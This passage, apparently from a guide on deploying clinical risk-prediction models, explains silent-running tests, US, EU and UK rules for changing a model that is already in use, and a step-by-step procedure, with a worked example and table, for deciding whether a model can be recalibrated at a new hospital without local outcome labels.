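In silent running, the hospital applies the model to current patients without showing staff the results. This exposes faults that may not appear in old records, such as a laboratory value that arrives after the prediction or a unit of measurement that the software misreads. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive and lets the hospital collect outcomes under usual care, before alerts can change them.

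The outcome rate largely determines how long silent running takes. Collecting 36 outcomes takes about 300 patients at a rate of 12% but 3,600 at a rate of 1%. The hospital must also wait for the last patients' outcomes to occur. If it recalibrates along the way, it should fit the correction on the earlier patients and test it unchanged on the later ones. The test should use limits that clinicians set beforehand, for example on the gap between predicted and observed outcomes and on missed cases at the treatment threshold.

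Running a model silently can't show how staff will respond to its alerts. A model may pass the silent test and still fail in practice because nurses ignore its alerts or doctors overtreat.

### Rules on changing a model in use

In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device usually needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific changes authorised in advance, then make them without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA's current recommendations for these plans are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

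A plan describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. In its December 2024 text, the FDA accepts that some changes may be automatic and that changes may differ between hospitals. It suggests limiting the range of automatic updates and asks which local conditions would justify a local update. A plan could therefore include automatic, site-specific recalibration.

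The harder requirement for a label-free update is proving that it works. The FDA expects independent test data, a justified reference standard for the true condition, and acceptance criteria set in advance. The manufacturer must not install an update that fails the criteria unless it can resolve the failure. In the agency's hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model for particular sites and checks it against patient outcomes and adverse events. If the manufacturer has to use a reference standard other than the one in the plan, it needs a new submission.

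The recalibration can therefore be calculated without outcome labels, but showing that it works probably requires them. A manufacturer might test the procedure at several hospitals where outcomes are known and strictly limit how much it can change predicted risks at other hospitals. The guidance doesn't address whether that could replace labelled tests at each new hospital, and the answer would depend on the device and its risks. These plans cover the manufacturer's changes, so a hospital should ask the vendor before adjusting a regulated product itself.

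In the European Union, a substantial change to a certified medical device generally requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a provision similar to the American plans. If a high-risk system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider specified in the documents for the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. For medical devices, these rules apply only after a transition period. In 2023, the UK regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, plans should be based on evidence and stay within set bounds, but the principles don't authorise any update by themselves.

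### A decision procedure

A hospital can work through the decision in this order:

1. Write down the outcome, the patients who will get a prediction, and the risk at which clinicians will act.
2. Compare the outcome definition, equipment, treatment and recording practices with those at the source hospital.
3. Check that the source data include enough patients of every kind that the hospital will see.
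4. List the explanations for any difference that fit both the records and what staff know about the hospital.
5. Calculate each patient's risk under every remaining explanation, and see whether the treatment decision changes.
6. If it changes for many patients, review a random sample of charts and recalibrate on the results if they show a clear error.
7. Run the chosen version silently, test it against limits set in advance, and confirm that the rules allow the change.
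8. Start with a way to return to the previous version, and keep checking a sample of outcomes.

In the three-risk example, suppose the hospital can't tell whether prevalence shift or a different mix of patients explains its higher rate. Patients with an original risk of 2% have a true risk of 2% or 4.1%, so they don't need treatment under either explanation. Patients at 30% have a true risk of 30% or 47.5%, so they do. The explanation affects the treatment decision only for patients at 8%, whose true risk is 8% or 15.5%. The hospital could use the model for the first two groups and leave the third to clinical judgement until it has labels.

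Step 5 protects patients only if the list of explanations is complete. In some situations the hospital should refuse a label-free correction altogether:

| Ground for refusal | Why the correction is unsafe | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | The source data contain no outcomes for some kinds of patient | Labels for those patients, or restricting the model to the others |
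| Changed outcome definition | The model predicts something other than what clinicians want to know | Chart reviews that measure how the definitions differ |
| Unexplained shift | Several corrections fit the records and lead to different treatment | Evidence of the cause, or local labels |
| High-stakes threshold | A small error could deny a patient vital care or lead to dangerous treatment | Enough labelled local patients to show that risks near the threshold are accurate |

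The unchanged model should also be withheld unless separate evidence shows that its predicted risks are right. Even with outcome labels, recalibration may not make a model useful. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* (2023) updated published models with outcomes from low-resource settings. For one model, the death rate from pneumonia was 3.2% in the original data and 9.6% in the test data. After recalibration, none of the models offered a substantial net benefit, which is reason enough not to use them for treatment decisions there.
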